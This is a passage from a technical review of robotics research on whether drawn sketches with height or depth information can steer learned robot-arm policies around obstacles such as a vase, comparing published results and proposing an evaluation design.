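RT-Trajectory's 2.5D sketches use colour to show height. A ray that slopes downward reaches each height only once, so the pixel and the height together fix a single point. An error in the height also shifts the point horizontally. On the ray through the middle of the vase, a 1-centimetre error moves the point about 1.5 centimetres along the table. If the camera were lower and the ray fell only 20 centimetres per horizontal metre, the same error would move it 5 centimetres.

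The colour runs from the lowest height to the highest, but Gu and colleagues don't say whether those heights come from one path or from the whole dataset. If they come from one path, a small lift and a large one could have the same colours.

The two versions of the policy did about equally well on most of the unfamiliar skills:

| Skill | Trials | Flat sketch | 2.5D sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place fruit | 12 | 75% | 75% |
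| Restock drawer | 12 | 92% | 67% |
| Swivel chair | 10 | 0% | 70% |
| Pick from chair | 8 | 0% | 38% |
| Upright and move | 6 | 33% | 50% |
| Move within drawer | 6 | 67% | 100% |
| Fold towel | 4 | 75% | 75% |

The two chair tasks account for the entire gap between the overall success rates of 50% and 67%. In the other 40 trials, each version succeeded 29 times.

Gu and colleagues explain that the flat-sketch policy had trouble inferring how high to pick, which is critical when the object is on a chair. The seat was at a height absent from the training data, so what the policy had learned was of little help. On skills from the training data, including height in the sketch made little difference. With picking sketches made from videos, the flat version succeeded in 94% of trials and the 2.5D version in 100%. With sketches drawn by code that a language model wrote, both versions succeeded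 in 89% of picking trials and 60% of drawer-opening trials.

The flat version did better at restocking the drawer, with 11 successes to the 2.5D version's 8. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about a third of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. The result for picking from a chair, 0 against 3 out of 8, could be chance too, but the swivel chair result is very unlikely to be. The two zeros may still make flat sketches look worse than they are, because the researchers chose the drawings using a 2.5D policy.

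In one case, Gu and colleagues gave both versions the same line, generated by a language model's code. The 2.5D policy lifted the object, while the flat-sketch policy moved it away from the camera. Both motions go up the image. With the camera from the vase example, a line that starts at table level 100 centimetres away could describe a lift of 15 centimetres or a push of 23 centimetres along the table. If the vase stood just behind the object, the push would knock it over but the lift would not.

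Adding heights also gives the user another way to make mistakes. Suppose somebody draws a line over the top of the vase and sets the height to 5 centimetres at the cup and the mat, but forgets to set it at the vase. The software interpolates a height of 5 centimetres there too, so the sketch places the gripper 50 centimetres behind the vase instead of above it.

### Taking the depth from the scene

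Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025) point out in *L2D2* that the depth cameras on many robots can't determine the intended depth of a drawn route, because the drawing is flat. A camera can measure the distance to the table behind a drawn line, but the user may have meant the gripper to pass well above the table.

*3D HAMSTER* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a system uses the surface depth anyway. HAMSTER's planner produces flat paths, while its executor works with three-dimensional points measured by depth cameras. Each point on the path takes on the depth of whatever surface it covers in the image. The paper calls this the "graffiti effect", because the path sticks to the scene like paint. In the vase example, a point meant to be 100 centimetres away and 20 centimetres above the table ends up on the table, 33 centimetres farther away. Where the line crosses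 the vase in the image, the path ends up on the vase's surface.

3D HAMSTER's planner instead outputs a depth in metres for every point, along with the pixel. It works from a colour image, a depth image and a written instruction. The software reverses the projection to get positions in the room,

X = (u − c₁) · d/f, Y = (v − c₂) · d/f, Z = d

where d is the predicted depth. It adds these positions to the measured points of the scene, coloured by their order along the path. A learned label tells the executor which points belong to the path and which to the scene.

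Hwang and colleagues compared how the same type of executor performed with no path, with flat paths from HAMSTER's planner and with paths from their own planner. The simulation covered 11 tasks and varied conditions such as lighting, textures and object sizes. On the real robot, partly completed tasks earned partial scores.

| Test | No path | Flat path | Path with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, unchanged scenes | 53.8% | 49.5% | 62.9% |
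| Simulation, average of all conditions | 36.6% | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Real robot, pressing buttons | 38% | 60% | 80% |
| Real robot, pouring | 50% | 45% | 68% |
| Real robot, pick-and-place | 30% | 46% | 62% |

Paths with depth did best in every row. Flat paths did slightly worse than no path in two rows, which Hwang and colleagues take as a sign that flat guidance can do harm. The evidence for harm is weak, because with 25 episodes per task, the gap between 53.8% and 49.5% is small enough to be chance. On the same benchmark, Li and colleagues found that flat paths helped a different executor, raising its success rate in unchanged scenes from 43% to 57%.

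The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth either. The two planners use different underlying models and training data, so part of the gain may come from a better planner.

For a detour, the accuracy of the predicted depth matters more than the success rate. In a test on 148 recorded pick-and-place tasks, Hwang and colleagues' planner put both the grasp and the release within 5 centimetres of the recorded positions in 41.9% of cases, and within 10 centimetres in 65.5%. Many of its errors are therefore larger than a gap of a few centimetres beside a vase. These figures cover only the endpoints, so the predicted depth could be more or less accurate in the middle of the route.

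No user draws these paths. If a user drew the flat part and a planner added the depth, the planner's depth values would be a guess at which of many routes the user meant. The resulting route would probably resemble the motions in the planner's training data.

Even so, the format is spreading. *CoDDP* (2026) represents the planned motion of each gripper on a two-armed robot as pixel positions with depth.

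Zhong, Peng and Vishwanath (2026) warn that blindly following a flat trace can be harmful when depth, hidden objects or contact matter. In *GT-VLA*, they keep the path flat but remove it at random during training, so that the policy also learns to act from the plain image and doesn't depend completely on the trace. This should protect the robot from misleading traces, but it also gives the policy practice at ignoring good ones.

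### Drawing the route twice

A second camera can supply the missing depth, so no guess is needed. A point in the first image defines one ray and the matching point in the second image defines another. Triangulation calculates where the two rays meet, which is where the gripper should go.

In practice, the rays from the two cameras rarely meet exactly. *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (2025) handles this by treating each flat path as a spread of likely pixels at each moment. Its method samples points along the rays from both cameras and keeps the pairs that agree within a set tolerance.

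The method also requires matching points between the two images. In *3DWay*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) use two views because depth images leave points in free space ambiguous. They train a model to place the same series of waypoints in both images, so the points match in order. But a person who draws two continuous lines doesn't mark which points match.

*Sketch-to-Skill* uses a neural network for the matching. The user draws the route on two photographs, ideally taken at right angles to each other. The network condenses each sketch into 32 numbers and uses both sets to produce a smooth three-dimensional curve. It learned to do this from recorded robot motions and their projections into the two views. Each sketch enters the network as an image of only 64 by 64 pixels. If the photograph shows a metre of table, one pixel covers about 1.6 centimetres, so a 3-centimetre gap beside a vase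 is about two pixels wide.

Where a line crosses itself, the network can also get the order of its segments wrong. In one simulated assembly task, varying the line's colour from start to end reduced the error in the reconstructed path by about a third.

The user's drawing then controls the robot less at each stage. First, the arm follows the reconstructed curve without using its cameras to correct the motion. Recordings of these runs then train a policy by behaviour cloning. Finally, the policy improves by reinforcement learning, trying variations and learning from rewards. Most of the reward is for completing the task, but a second network adds a bonus when the motion resembles the sketched ones, so the drawing is a preference at this stage. Learning went about equally well with bonus weights from 0.005 to 0.1, but much worse at 0.5.

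On a real robot, the cloned policy took bread from a toaster and put it on a plate in 36% of attempts. Reinforcement learning raised this to about 80%. The sketches didn't show when to close the gripper, so the robot had to learn that itself.

Using two views also requires the person to draw precisely. If the second camera is 1 metre away and has a focal length of 600 pixels, a 30-pixel slip in its image shifts the reconstructed point by 5 centimetres.

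Mehta and colleagues asked 12 first-time users to teach a robot to scoop from a bowl and put a block in a bin. They tried drawing in two views, drawing in one view and entering heights, and using L2D2's own interface. In the block task, the drawings in the two views were often misaligned with each other, and the reconstructed paths were poor. Participants also complained that "specifying the height of keypoints is not clear", and wrong heights made the robot miss the block. Even when experienced users drew in two views, the robot often failed to reach a block accurately. Mehta and colleagues suspect that people find it hard to picture one motion from two angles.

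Eleven of the 12 participants preferred L2D2 to the other drawing interfaces, and its policies succeeded more often. But the comparison favoured L2D2 in some ways. Its training data included one physical demonstration for every four drawings, while the other drawing methods had only drawings from the participants. Mehta and colleagues also used simplified versions of the rival systems and seem to have left out Sketch-to-Skill's reinforcement learning. The misaligned drawings are therefore stronger evidence against two-view sketching than the success rates are.

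L2D2 asks for a single drawing and tries to lose as little as possible by placing the camera well. Mehta and colleagues measure the loss as

Var(Z) / (Var(X) + Var(Y) + Var(Z))

where the variances describe how widely the gripper's possible positions spread in each direction, as seen from the camera. If the gripper moves evenly through a space 80 centimetres wide, 60 deep and 30 high, a camera looking straight down loses about 8% of the variance. A camera looking along the depth loses 33%, and one looking along the width loses 59%.

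The 8% loss includes all the information about height, which is what matters to a user who wants the cup to pass over the vase.

L2D2 trains a network to turn each pixel into a position in the room, using randomly sampled gripper positions and minimising the squared error. When many positions share a pixel, the prediction with the lowest squared error is their average. If half of them are in front of the vase and half behind it, the average may be inside the vase. The physical demonstrations help because they show which positions the task uses. But they also pull the reconstruction toward the demonstrated routes, so they would help little with a drawn detour that no demonstration resembles.

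### What a gripper path still omits

Even a perfect three-dimensional path would describe only the centre of the gripper, and everything attached to that centre also has to clear the vase.

The most obvious thing a flat drawing leaves out is the object the gripper is carrying. If the gripper passes 35 centimetres above the table, it clears the 30-centimetre vase by 5 centimetres, but a cup whose base hangs 10 centimetres below the gripper's centre would hit the vase on the same path.

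Orientation matters for a similar reason. A 30-centimetre spoon held at its middle sticks out 15 centimetres on either side of the gripper's path if it lies across the path, but hardly at all if it points along the path. Tilting the gripper can also spill the cup. In L2D2, the user sets the gripper's rotation at chosen points on the line with three sliders. When 3DWay's paths control a robot directly, the gripper always grasps from above, which Huang and colleagues consider adequate only for simple tasks.

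The elbow can hit the vase even if the gripper and the cup stay clear. RT-Trajectory's arm has seven joints, one more than it needs to put the gripper at a given position and angle. On many arms of this kind, the elbow can swing around the line from shoulder to wrist while the gripper stays still. If the upper arm and forearm are each 40 centimetres long and the wrist is 60 centimetres from the shoulder, the elbow can be anywhere the joints and the table allow on a circle about 53 centimetres across. A line drawn for the gripper doesn't specify where on that circle the elbow should be.

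RT-Trajectory's colours carry some information about relative speed but none about absolute speed, so a motion that takes 5 seconds produces the same sketch as the same motion stretched to 20 seconds. Absolute speed matters if the robot has to stop near the vase. An arm that can decelerate at 2 m/s² needs about 6 cm to stop from 0.5 m/s, but only 0.25 cm from 0.1 m/s.

Li and colleagues list force among the things HAMSTER's paths can't convey. Force matters a great deal for gripping the cup without dropping or crushing it. For passing the vase, it matters only if something touches the vase, in which case a low force limit might prevent a break.

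## Can a sketch make a robot go around an object?

When a robot arm carries a cup past a vase, its path has the same endpoints whichever side it takes. A policy that uses only the endpoints of a sketch will choose a side based on its training and the camera image. Redrawing the line around the other side shows whether the policy also uses the middle of the sketch.

### Two routes of the same kind

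The terms "near side" and "far side" are harder to apply to a path that doubles back or loops than to a simple curve. Topology distinguishes paths more exactly, by homotopy class. According to *Search-based Path Planning for a High Dimensional Manipulator in Cluttered Environments* (2021), two curves with the same endpoints belong to the same homotopy class if one can change continuously into the other without crossing an obstacle. A wide path around the far side of the vase is therefore in the same class as a tight path around that side, but in a different class from a near-side path, because it would have to pass through the vase to become one.

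The paper's method finds a path's class by counting crossings. If the cup is on the left of a flat table and the mat is on the right, a beam can be drawn from the vase's centre to the far edge of the table. The method writes a letter each time the path crosses the beam from left to right, and the same letter with a bar each time it crosses back. It then deletes neighbouring pairs made up of a letter and its barred version. A far-side path leaves one letter and a near-side path leaves none. If the gripper crosses the beam, backs up and crosses again, its three letters reduce to one, so its path is still in the far-side class. A gripper that circles the whole vase before going to the mat leaves two letters, which puts its path in a third class.

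*SHINE* (2024), a paper about robots moving through crowds, compares two paths by joining one to the reverse of the other to make a loop. It then computes a number that is 0 if the loop doesn't enclose the obstacle and 1 or −1 if it does. If the two paths were a drawn line and the path the arm took, 0 would mean that the arm passed the obstacle on the drawn side.

An arm can also go over the vase. *Entanglement-Free Trajectory Planning for Tethered Mobile Robots with a Slack Tether* (2026) points out that only obstacles that fully puncture the workspace create separate classes of path. A vase on a table doesn't do that. In three dimensions, you can lift a far-side path over the rim and lower it on the near side without touching anything, so all direct routes past the vase belong to the same class. For a robot arm, it makes more sense to record whether it passed on the near side, on the far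 side or over the top.

### Why the side matters more than the average distance

A path that passes an object on the wrong side can be closer to the drawing, by both mean and maximum deviation, than one that passes on the correct side. In the earlier scene, the cup and the mat are 40 centimetres apart, the vase stands halfway between them, and the drawn line swings out 12 centimetres on the far side. By the same five-point measure as before, the mirror image of that line, on the near side, deviates from the drawing by 10.3 centimetres on average and 23.3 at most. A path that stays on the far side but swings out much too wide, through (10, 26), (20, 36) and (30, 26), deviates by 11.2 centimetres on average and 24 at most. If the user chose the far side because a laptop was open on the near side, the wide swing would be much better.

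A compromise between the two sides can also be worse than either. Suppose the demonstrators always passed 12 centimetres to the near side, and a policy goes a fraction w of the way from that habit to the drawn line. Counting the far side as positive, it passes the vase's centre at

y = 24w − 12 centimetres

The vase has a radius of 5 centimetres and the gripper extends 4 centimetres to either side, so the arm needs 9 centimetres. It hits the vase for any w between about 0.13 and 0.87. A policy that ignores the line completely would at least spare the vase. (A policy that predicts probabilities for its actions, as RT-Trajectory does, can commit to one side instead of averaging, but it might commit to the wrong one.)

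### What the existing tests counted

Three systems come close to testing a drawn detour: *AnyUser*, *MolmoAct* and *Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026). *Action-Sketcher* lets people edit a robot's drawn plan before the robot moves.

| Test | Side passed | Clearance | Contact | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyUser, driving around a couch | Shown in one example | No | No | Nothing |
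| AnyUser, wiping a table but avoiding a cup | No | No | Probably, as a failed task | Completed tasks |
| Action-Sketcher, redrawing a plan for safety | No | No | No | Nothing |
| MolmoAct, steering to another bowl | No obstacle | No | No | Progress towards the right bowl |

In AnyUser's couch example, a user's line leads around a couch and under a dining table in a simulated living room. The wheeled robot follows the line segment by segment, checking that it has room under the table before driving on. The line probably determined the route, since the robot chooses a command for each segment of the sketch. But this is a single run, and the researchers don't show one where the line goes around the couch the other way. Their simulator detected collisions, but they don't report collisions separately in any of their four main measures.

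The table-wiping task in AnyUser's user study is closer to the vase problem, because participants were told to use a real arm to wipe part of a table while "avoiding the cup". A task with a safety violation didn't count as complete, so knocking over the cup would presumably have counted as a failure. The high completion rates are mildly encouraging, but they don't show whether the drawing kept the arm away from the cup, because the arm's motion-planning software can avoid collisions by itself and most participants could also add written instructions.

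For each step of a task, Action-Sketcher's model marks the camera image with boxes around objects, points to touch or move to, and arrows for motion. The policy then acts on the marked image. Before it does, a person can pause the robot and change the marks, which takes 3 to 5 seconds per step.

Tan and colleagues illustrate two cases in which a user edits the model's drawn plan. In one, the user corrects a misplaced box and arrow. In the other, the plan is already valid, but the user redraws it to impose a preference or a safety constraint. Someone protecting a vase would want to make the second kind of edit, but the paper only illustrates it and doesn't report how often the robot complied.

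Human edits to the plan raised the share of steps the robot completed from 52% to 75% for tidying a table, from 27.6% to 44% for pouring tea, and from 67% to 85.5% for picking and placing objects. These gains show that the policy responds to the marks. But people were correcting the plan so that the task would work, so the results don't show whether the policy would follow an edit that the task didn't need.

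The arrows are also a limited way to draw a detour. Each has only a start and an end, so a single arrow from the cup to the mat would point straight through the vase. Going around the vase requires at least two arrows that meet at a point beside it. When Tan and colleagues removed the arrows, success at stacking blocks in simulation fell from 34.5% to 29.9%, but with about 100 trials, that difference could easily be due to chance.

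### MolmoAct's two bowls

*MolmoAct* measured how often a drawing changed where a robot arm went. Users drew a five-point path to redirect the arm from one bowl to another. The 75% success rate is an average of partial scores over 15 trials, with 0.5 for heading towards the correct bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it.

The individual scores give a clearer picture:

| What the arm achieved | Steered by drawing | Steered by a new sentence |
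|---|---|---|
| Headed towards the right bowl | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Grasped it | 9 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Lifted it | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Average score | 0.75 | 0.41 |

The robot went the way the user drew in 14 out of 15 trials, but it finished the task in fewer than half of them. The first result is more relevant to whether a drawing can redirect an arm, although the policy may have needed only the end of each line to go the right way.

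According to the appendix, the researchers collected 200 demonstrations for this task (the main text gives 100), and in half of them the operator explored other paths to the same bowl. The policy could therefore have learned that the route matters, but the test didn't check whether it had.

*MolmoAct* also reports that the arm often followed the drawn path across the image but drifted towards or away from the camera, because steering by a flat drawing bypasses the model's own depth estimate. This drift would affect detours in particular, since with a camera facing the table from the front, it could take the arm past the wrong side of the vase.

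### Detours without drawings

*DetAug* (2026) shows that a policy can learn a range of detours without sketches. The researchers added random detours to demonstrations recorded in free space and trained a policy that takes a label as an extra input. When the robot runs, the software samples several labels, predicts the path each would produce, and executes the path with the lowest collision cost. On the SafeLIBERO benchmark, the robot's rate of completing tasks without a collision was more than 20 percentage points higher than with the next best method.

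This makes a drawn detour look feasible. If the software chose the label whose path best matched a user's line, the same policy might follow the line around a vase. That would still need testing, because the robot would have to follow the particular route the user drew, while any clear route satisfies a collision cost.

*DetAug* also found that a policy trained with information about the obstacles' shapes made "only weak use of it". So even if the arm's camera shows the vase, a user can't assume that the policy will correct a line that passes too close to it.

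### What the line doesn't tell the robot

The same line can come from different intentions. One user might go around the far side to keep the cup away from the vase, another because flowers hang over the near side, and a third because of the laptop. A fourth might have meant to draw a straight line past the vase but let the pen slip. Gu and colleagues' idea of stricter enforcement near fragile objects would help the first user, but the robot would have to know that the vase was the reason for the curve.

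The line doesn't specify a margin either. In the example, it passes 7 centimetres from the vase's surface. The user may have measured that gap carefully or thought anything on the far side would do. If the robot strays 4 centimetres towards the vase, that is a serious error in the first case, but in the second it matters only if something touches the vase.

Some training methods encourage a policy to treat a small bend in a sketch as noise. Tan and colleagues added small random shifts to their training sketches, as Li and colleagues did for HAMSTER's executor. If a user moves an arrow a centimetre farther from a vase, the robot's path may therefore not change.

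Text could supply some of the information that a sketch lacks. AnyUser accepts text with the drawing, and its training data include instructions such as "wipe countertop avoiding plant". Removing the users' text lowered completion only from 60.9% to 59.4%, and completion with strict adherence from 48.4% to 47.1%, so the text added little to the sketch for most tasks in that dataset. These averages are weak evidence about the rarer tasks in which the text explains a detour. Even if the network interpreted the explanation correctly, none of its seven commands can specify a distance to keep from the plant.

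### When the vase moves

Suppose that after the user finishes drawing, somebody pushes the vase 12 centimetres towards the far side of the table, so that its centre is on the drawn line. The direct route from the cup to the mat, which used to run through the vase, now passes 12 centimetres from its centre and leaves a 3-centimetre gap between the vase and the gripper.

In the earlier toy example, a policy reproduces a fraction w of the drawn bulge, so it passes 12w centimetres to the far side of the direct route. The results reverse when the vase moves:

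| Policy | Vase in its original place | Vase moved onto the line |
|---|---|---|
| Traces the line (w = 1) | Clears it by 3 cm | Hits it |
| Goes halfway (w = 0.5) | Hits it | Hits it |
| Takes the direct route (w = 0) | Hits it | Clears it by 3 cm |

At first, the arm avoids the vase only if w is at least 0.75, but after the move it does so only if w is 0.25 or less. The policy that follows the drawing most closely therefore now hits the vase, which the user drew the curve to avoid.

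The right alternative depends on why the user drew the detour. If they only wanted to protect the vase, the direct route is fine. If flowers hang over the vase's near side, the arm should still go around the far side, now swinging out at least 21 centimetres. If they wanted to keep the cup away from the laptop, which hasn't moved, the direct route brings the cup closer to it than they wanted.

One possible rule is that the robot follows the line except where something blocks it. *Close&Safe* (2026) does this for tasks such as wiping and polishing. When a new obstacle blocks the planned path, its method looks for the detour that departs least from the plan and rejoins the plan as soon as it can.

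A rule that minimises departure from the drawn line preserves most of a drawing, but can reverse the user's choice of side. Suppose the vase ends up slightly beyond the line, with its centre 15 centimetres from the direct route. The robot would have to leave the line by 6 centimetres to pass the vase on the near side, or by 12 to pass it on the far side. The rule therefore sends the robot along the near side, where the flowers are.

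A stronger rule keeps the arm away from obstacles whatever the instruction is. In *From Perception to Assistance* (2026), a remote operator deliberately swept an arm towards traffic cones. In the plotted sweep, the commanded path went 6 centimetres into a cone, but the robot's hand never came closer than 18 centimetres. (This distance was measured from a reference point on the hand, so the gap from the hand's surface was smaller.) If a drawn line replaced the operator's commands, this kind of control would probably keep the arm from hitting the moved vase. It might also prevent the arm from passing 7 centimetres from a vase that hadn't moved, even if the user had drawn exactly that path.

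How the arm avoids an object also matters. *LAGO Policy* (2026) describes an arm that was pouring from a teapot when a simple safety filter made it dodge upwards. The motion became jerky, the gripper opened, and the teapot tipped over. The same could happen to a full cup if the arm suddenly rose to clear a vase.

AnyUser's rule of skipping the rest of a blocked segment creates a different problem, because the robot starts the next segment from wherever it stopped. Suppose a drawn line runs straight for 50 centimetres and then turns left, and someone puts a vase 40 centimetres along the first stretch. The robot halts after 10 centimetres, turns left, and drives parallel to the second stretch but 40 centimetres short of it. It misses the vase but may hit whatever the line was meant to go around.

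Action-Sketcher can draw a new plan partway through a task, and its training includes examples of doing so when the scene changes. A user who is still watching can correct the new plan before the arm acts on it. This is probably the safest of these responses because the person who knows the reason for the detour gets to decide again, but it helps much less if that person left after drawing the line.

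### A test with fixed endpoints

To test whether a policy follows drawn detours, researchers could keep the cup, the vase and the mat in the same places and change only the middle of the drawn line. The camera would be overhead so that the two sides of the vase look different in the image. A foam copy could replace the vase. Researchers should finalize all the drawings before the first trial, because choosing drawings that work, as Gu and colleagues did, would hide the errors this test is meant to find.

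The most important drawings are a line that passes the vase on its far side and the mirror image of that line. Others could pass the vase at 12, 16 and 20 centimetres on the same side, to test whether the arm stays farther from the vase when the line does. At least one should be a route that no demonstrator would take, such as a full circle around the vase before going to the mat, because an arm that makes the circle can't just be repeating routes from its demonstrations.

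The test also needs a control in which the sketch marks the cup and the mat but has no line between them. This shows which side the arm usually takes without a drawn route. A policy trained only on unbroken lines may behave oddly when the line is missing, so researchers could also train a second copy on endpoint marks alone.

The table uses invented results to show why the control and the mirror image matter. It gives the number of trials, out of 20, in which the arm passed on the far side.

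| Drawing | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Line around the far side | 19 | 20 |
| Line around the near side | 2 | 17 |
| Endpoints only | 12 | 18 |

Switching the line from the far side to the near side lowers policy A's share of far-side passes by 85 percentage points and policy B's by only 15. Policy B mostly goes around the far side whichever line is drawn, so somebody who tested only the far-side line would prefer it. The two policies' success rates could also be identical, because both might put the cup on the mat every time.

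Researchers should report the side passed, the minimum clearance, any contact and task success separately, because a combined score can be high even when the robot fails to go around the object. *From Seeing to Doing* (2025), for example, uses a language model to grade predicted paths and tells it to prioritize correct start and end points over avoiding obstacles. A path with perfect endpoints that clips an obstacle could still score reasonably well.

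Clearance should be the smallest gap between the vase and any part of the arm, gripper or cup, since measuring from the gripper's centre overstates it. Contact can be scored as in *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026), which counts a collision whenever the robot or the object it carries visibly touches an obstacle, and puts the obstacles in the same positions for every policy it compares.

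In a second round, the researchers could move the vase onto the line after the drawing is finished. No single response would be correct, so they would need to distinguish between the possible ones. The arm might follow the line and hit the vase, pass the moved vase on the side the user drew, take any clear route, or stop. A user who knew which to expect could decide whether it was safe to draw the line and walk away.

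## What makes a policy follow the line more strictly, and what does that cost?

Engineers can make a robot follow a drawn line more strictly by intervening at several points between the drawing input and the motor commands. The weakest methods only change how the policy receives the line. Stronger methods compare the policy's planned movements with the line, and the strongest bypass the policy or stop the arm when it strays.

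### Making the line easier to read

In the small test described earlier, Li and colleagues found that RVT-2 completed more tasks when HAMSTER supplied the path as a separate image instead of drawing it over the scene. RVT-2 then receives six numbers per pixel instead of three. Three give the colours of the plain photograph, and three give the colours of an image that contains only the path.

Across the two camera positions, RVT-2 completed 19 of 20 tasks with the separate image and 11 of 20 without it, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. These figures count completed tasks, so they are only indirect evidence of how closely the policy followed the line. Closer following is a likely cause of the improvement, since most of RVT-2's failures came from leaving the path. But a clearer image would also help a policy that used only the line's endpoints.

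Some policies can't use this design. 3D Diffuser Actor relies on a pre-trained image encoder that accepts only three channels.

Li and colleagues also tried to make the executor depend more on the path by removing or simplifying the written instruction. In simulation, 3D Diffuser Actor did worse without the instruction and slightly worse with a simplified one, probably because its network uses the words to pick out the relevant parts of the image. Withholding information can make a policy rely more on the line, but the policy can then no longer use that information for anything else.

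*MolmoAct* describes drawing the user's trace on the new camera image at each step. The line is still a hint, because no part of the running system compares the arm's motion with it.

### Choosing among the policy's proposals

A policy that generates its movements from random noise produces a different movement each time it runs. Zhang and Shah (2026), in *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement*, use this variation to steer a policy without retraining it. A vision-language model draws a trace on the first camera image. The policy then proposes five short movements at a time. The software projects each one onto the image and measures its distance from the nearest segment of the trace, and the robot executes the closest. The scoring takes less than a millisecond, and the robot still runs at 15 steps per second.

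Zhang and Shah report that the method raised success rates by an average of 12.6% in simulation and 35% on real robots. These figures don't measure how closely the robot followed the trace. A user's line could replace the machine's trace with no other change, but the robot could still choose only among movements that the policy proposes.

Suppose one proposal in 20 heads for the far side of the vase. The chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With 32 proposals, it is about 81%. If the policy never proposes the far side, sampling more proposals will not help. In Zhang and Shah's simulations, the gains levelled off beyond eight samples.

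They also found larger gains on harder tasks, possibly because the policy's proposals vary more when it is doing badly. That would be a problem for a drawn detour on an easy task. When the robot carries a cup past a vase, for example, the proposals may all take the usual side, leaving none that follows the detour.

The score also ignores the order of the segments and doesn't reward progress, because it measures only the distance to the nearest segment. A proposal to hover over the line would therefore score perfectly.

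### Pulling the proposals towards the line

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, intervene earlier, while the policy is still generating its plan. Their main tests use a diffusion policy, which starts from noise and refines it into a plan over many steps. The software measures how far a plan τ is from a user's sketch z by adding up the distances between matching points:

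ξ(τ, z) = Σ ‖sₜ − zₜ‖

Here sₜ is the planned position at time t and zₜ is the matching point of the sketch. The sketch specifies 3D positions, so the software doesn't have to estimate their depth.

In guided diffusion, each refinement step moves the plan partly towards motions that resemble the demonstrations and partly in the direction that reduces ξ. A number β sets how strongly the step is directed towards reducing ξ. The sketch is therefore a preference, and β plays the same role as the weight λ.

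Adding the two pulls together can produce a plan that satisfies neither, such as one halfway between the usual route and the drawn one. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the refinement several times at each noise level before moving to the next. They call this stochastic sampling. The probability of each plan is then roughly proportional to

p(τ) · e^(−ξ(τ, z))

where p(τ) is its probability without the sketch. Suppose the policy takes the near side of the vase 95% of the time and the far side 5% of the time. The user draws the far side, and ξ is 0 for the far-side plan and 5 for the near-side one. The products are 0.05 and about 0.006, so the arm now takes the far side about 89% of the time. A plan that runs through the vase stays improbable however close it is to the line, because the demonstrations contain nothing like it. The same multiplication limits what a sketch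 can do. If the policy took the far side only once in a million runs, the sketch would raise that to about once in 6,700.

Wang and colleagues tested the methods in a simulated maze, using a policy trained on routes that never hit a wall. They used 100 starting places, each with a sketch that might run through walls, and generated 32 plans for each. The distances are in the maze's own units.

| Method | Distance of the closest plan | Average distance of all plans | Plans that hit a wall |
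|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.27 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Choosing the closest of the unsteered plans | 0.16 | 0.28 | 1% |
| Guided diffusion | 0.11 | 0.18 | 6% |
| Stochastic sampling | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1% |

These figures measure distance from users' sketches, which papers on drawn paths rarely report. But they describe plans in a maze, not the path an arm executed. Some of the remaining distance is desirable, because a plan has to leave the sketch wherever the sketch crosses a wall.

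A second policy produced nearly the same plan every time, so the software had nothing to choose from. The policy's closest plan was no nearer to the sketch than its average one.

A block-stacking test shows that strong guidance can have drawbacks. Users drew sketches in virtual reality to show which block a simulated arm should handle next. Wang and colleagues compared choosing the unsteered plan closest to the sketch with two versions of guided diffusion.

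| Result | Closest unsteered plan | Guidance throughout | Guidance in the first half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the intended block | 33% | 86% | 83% |
| Picked or placed a block successfully | 100% | 15% | 84% |
| Did both | 33% | 15% | 67% |

When guidance stayed on throughout the refinement, the arm usually moved toward the correct block but then failed to handle it. Turning guidance off for the second half solved most of this problem, because the policy could work out the details from what it had learned.

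A plotted example shows the cost of the solution. Guidance throughout produced a curved path like the user's sketch. Guidance in the first half produced a straight path of the kind in the training data, leading to the correct block. For stacking blocks, that is an improvement. For protecting a vase, it would remove the detour and keep the endpoint. (Normalized goal modulation also fades out the plan late in the refinement, so it might smooth away a drawn bend in the same way.)

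### What later steering methods changed

Stronger guidance doesn't reliably make a policy follow it more strictly. Chen, Ruan and Kingston (2026), in *Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization*, tested this with guidance that steered a policy away from obstacles rather than towards a sketch. A simulated robot had to push a T-shaped block without entering forbidden areas. With weak guidance, it entered one in 66% of episodes. Increasing the guidance weight tenfold reduced this to 6%, but another tenfold increase raised it to 52%. At that highest weight, using 100 refinement steps instead of 10 lowered the rate to 8%, but each decision then took about 0.9 seconds instead of 0.09.

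Chen and colleagues' own method uses a policy that turns noise into a movement in a single step. The software searches for starting noise whose resulting movement satisfies the requirement. They tested it on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of ten simulated tasks, with an obstacle moving across the arm's usual path:

| Method | Episodes with a collision | Success without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 92% | 8% |
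| Best of 32 proposals | 94% | 6% |
| Guidance during refinement, at three strengths | 14–40% | 50–60% |
| Searching over the starting noise | 2–6% | 80–86% |

The guided policy was π0.5, while the other rows use a one-step policy. The obstacle didn't appear in the policy's camera images in these tests, so any avoidance came from the steering. Choosing the best of 32 proposals didn't help here, presumably because nearly all followed the blocked route. *VLS* (2026) similarly argues that choosing among candidates takes too many samples when a requirement is fine-grained. On a real arm lifting a block, the noise search succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 4 for the best of several proposals and 2 without steering.

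This search could use a drawn line instead of the obstacle and penalize every planned point outside a set tolerance. It would still be limited to movements the policy can produce. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026) derives this limit for its own method, which makes adjustments during the generation process. A movement with zero probability before steering still has zero probability afterwards. *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026) regards this as a general weakness of steering methods and argues that some preferences require actions outside the policy's existing range. A full circle around the vase would probably require such actions.

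### Executing the path literally

The most reliable way to make a robot follow a drawn route is to leave out the learned policy. Gu and colleagues tested this with an inverse-kinematics planner, which calculates the joint angles that put the gripper at each given position and moves the arm through them without observing the scene along the way.

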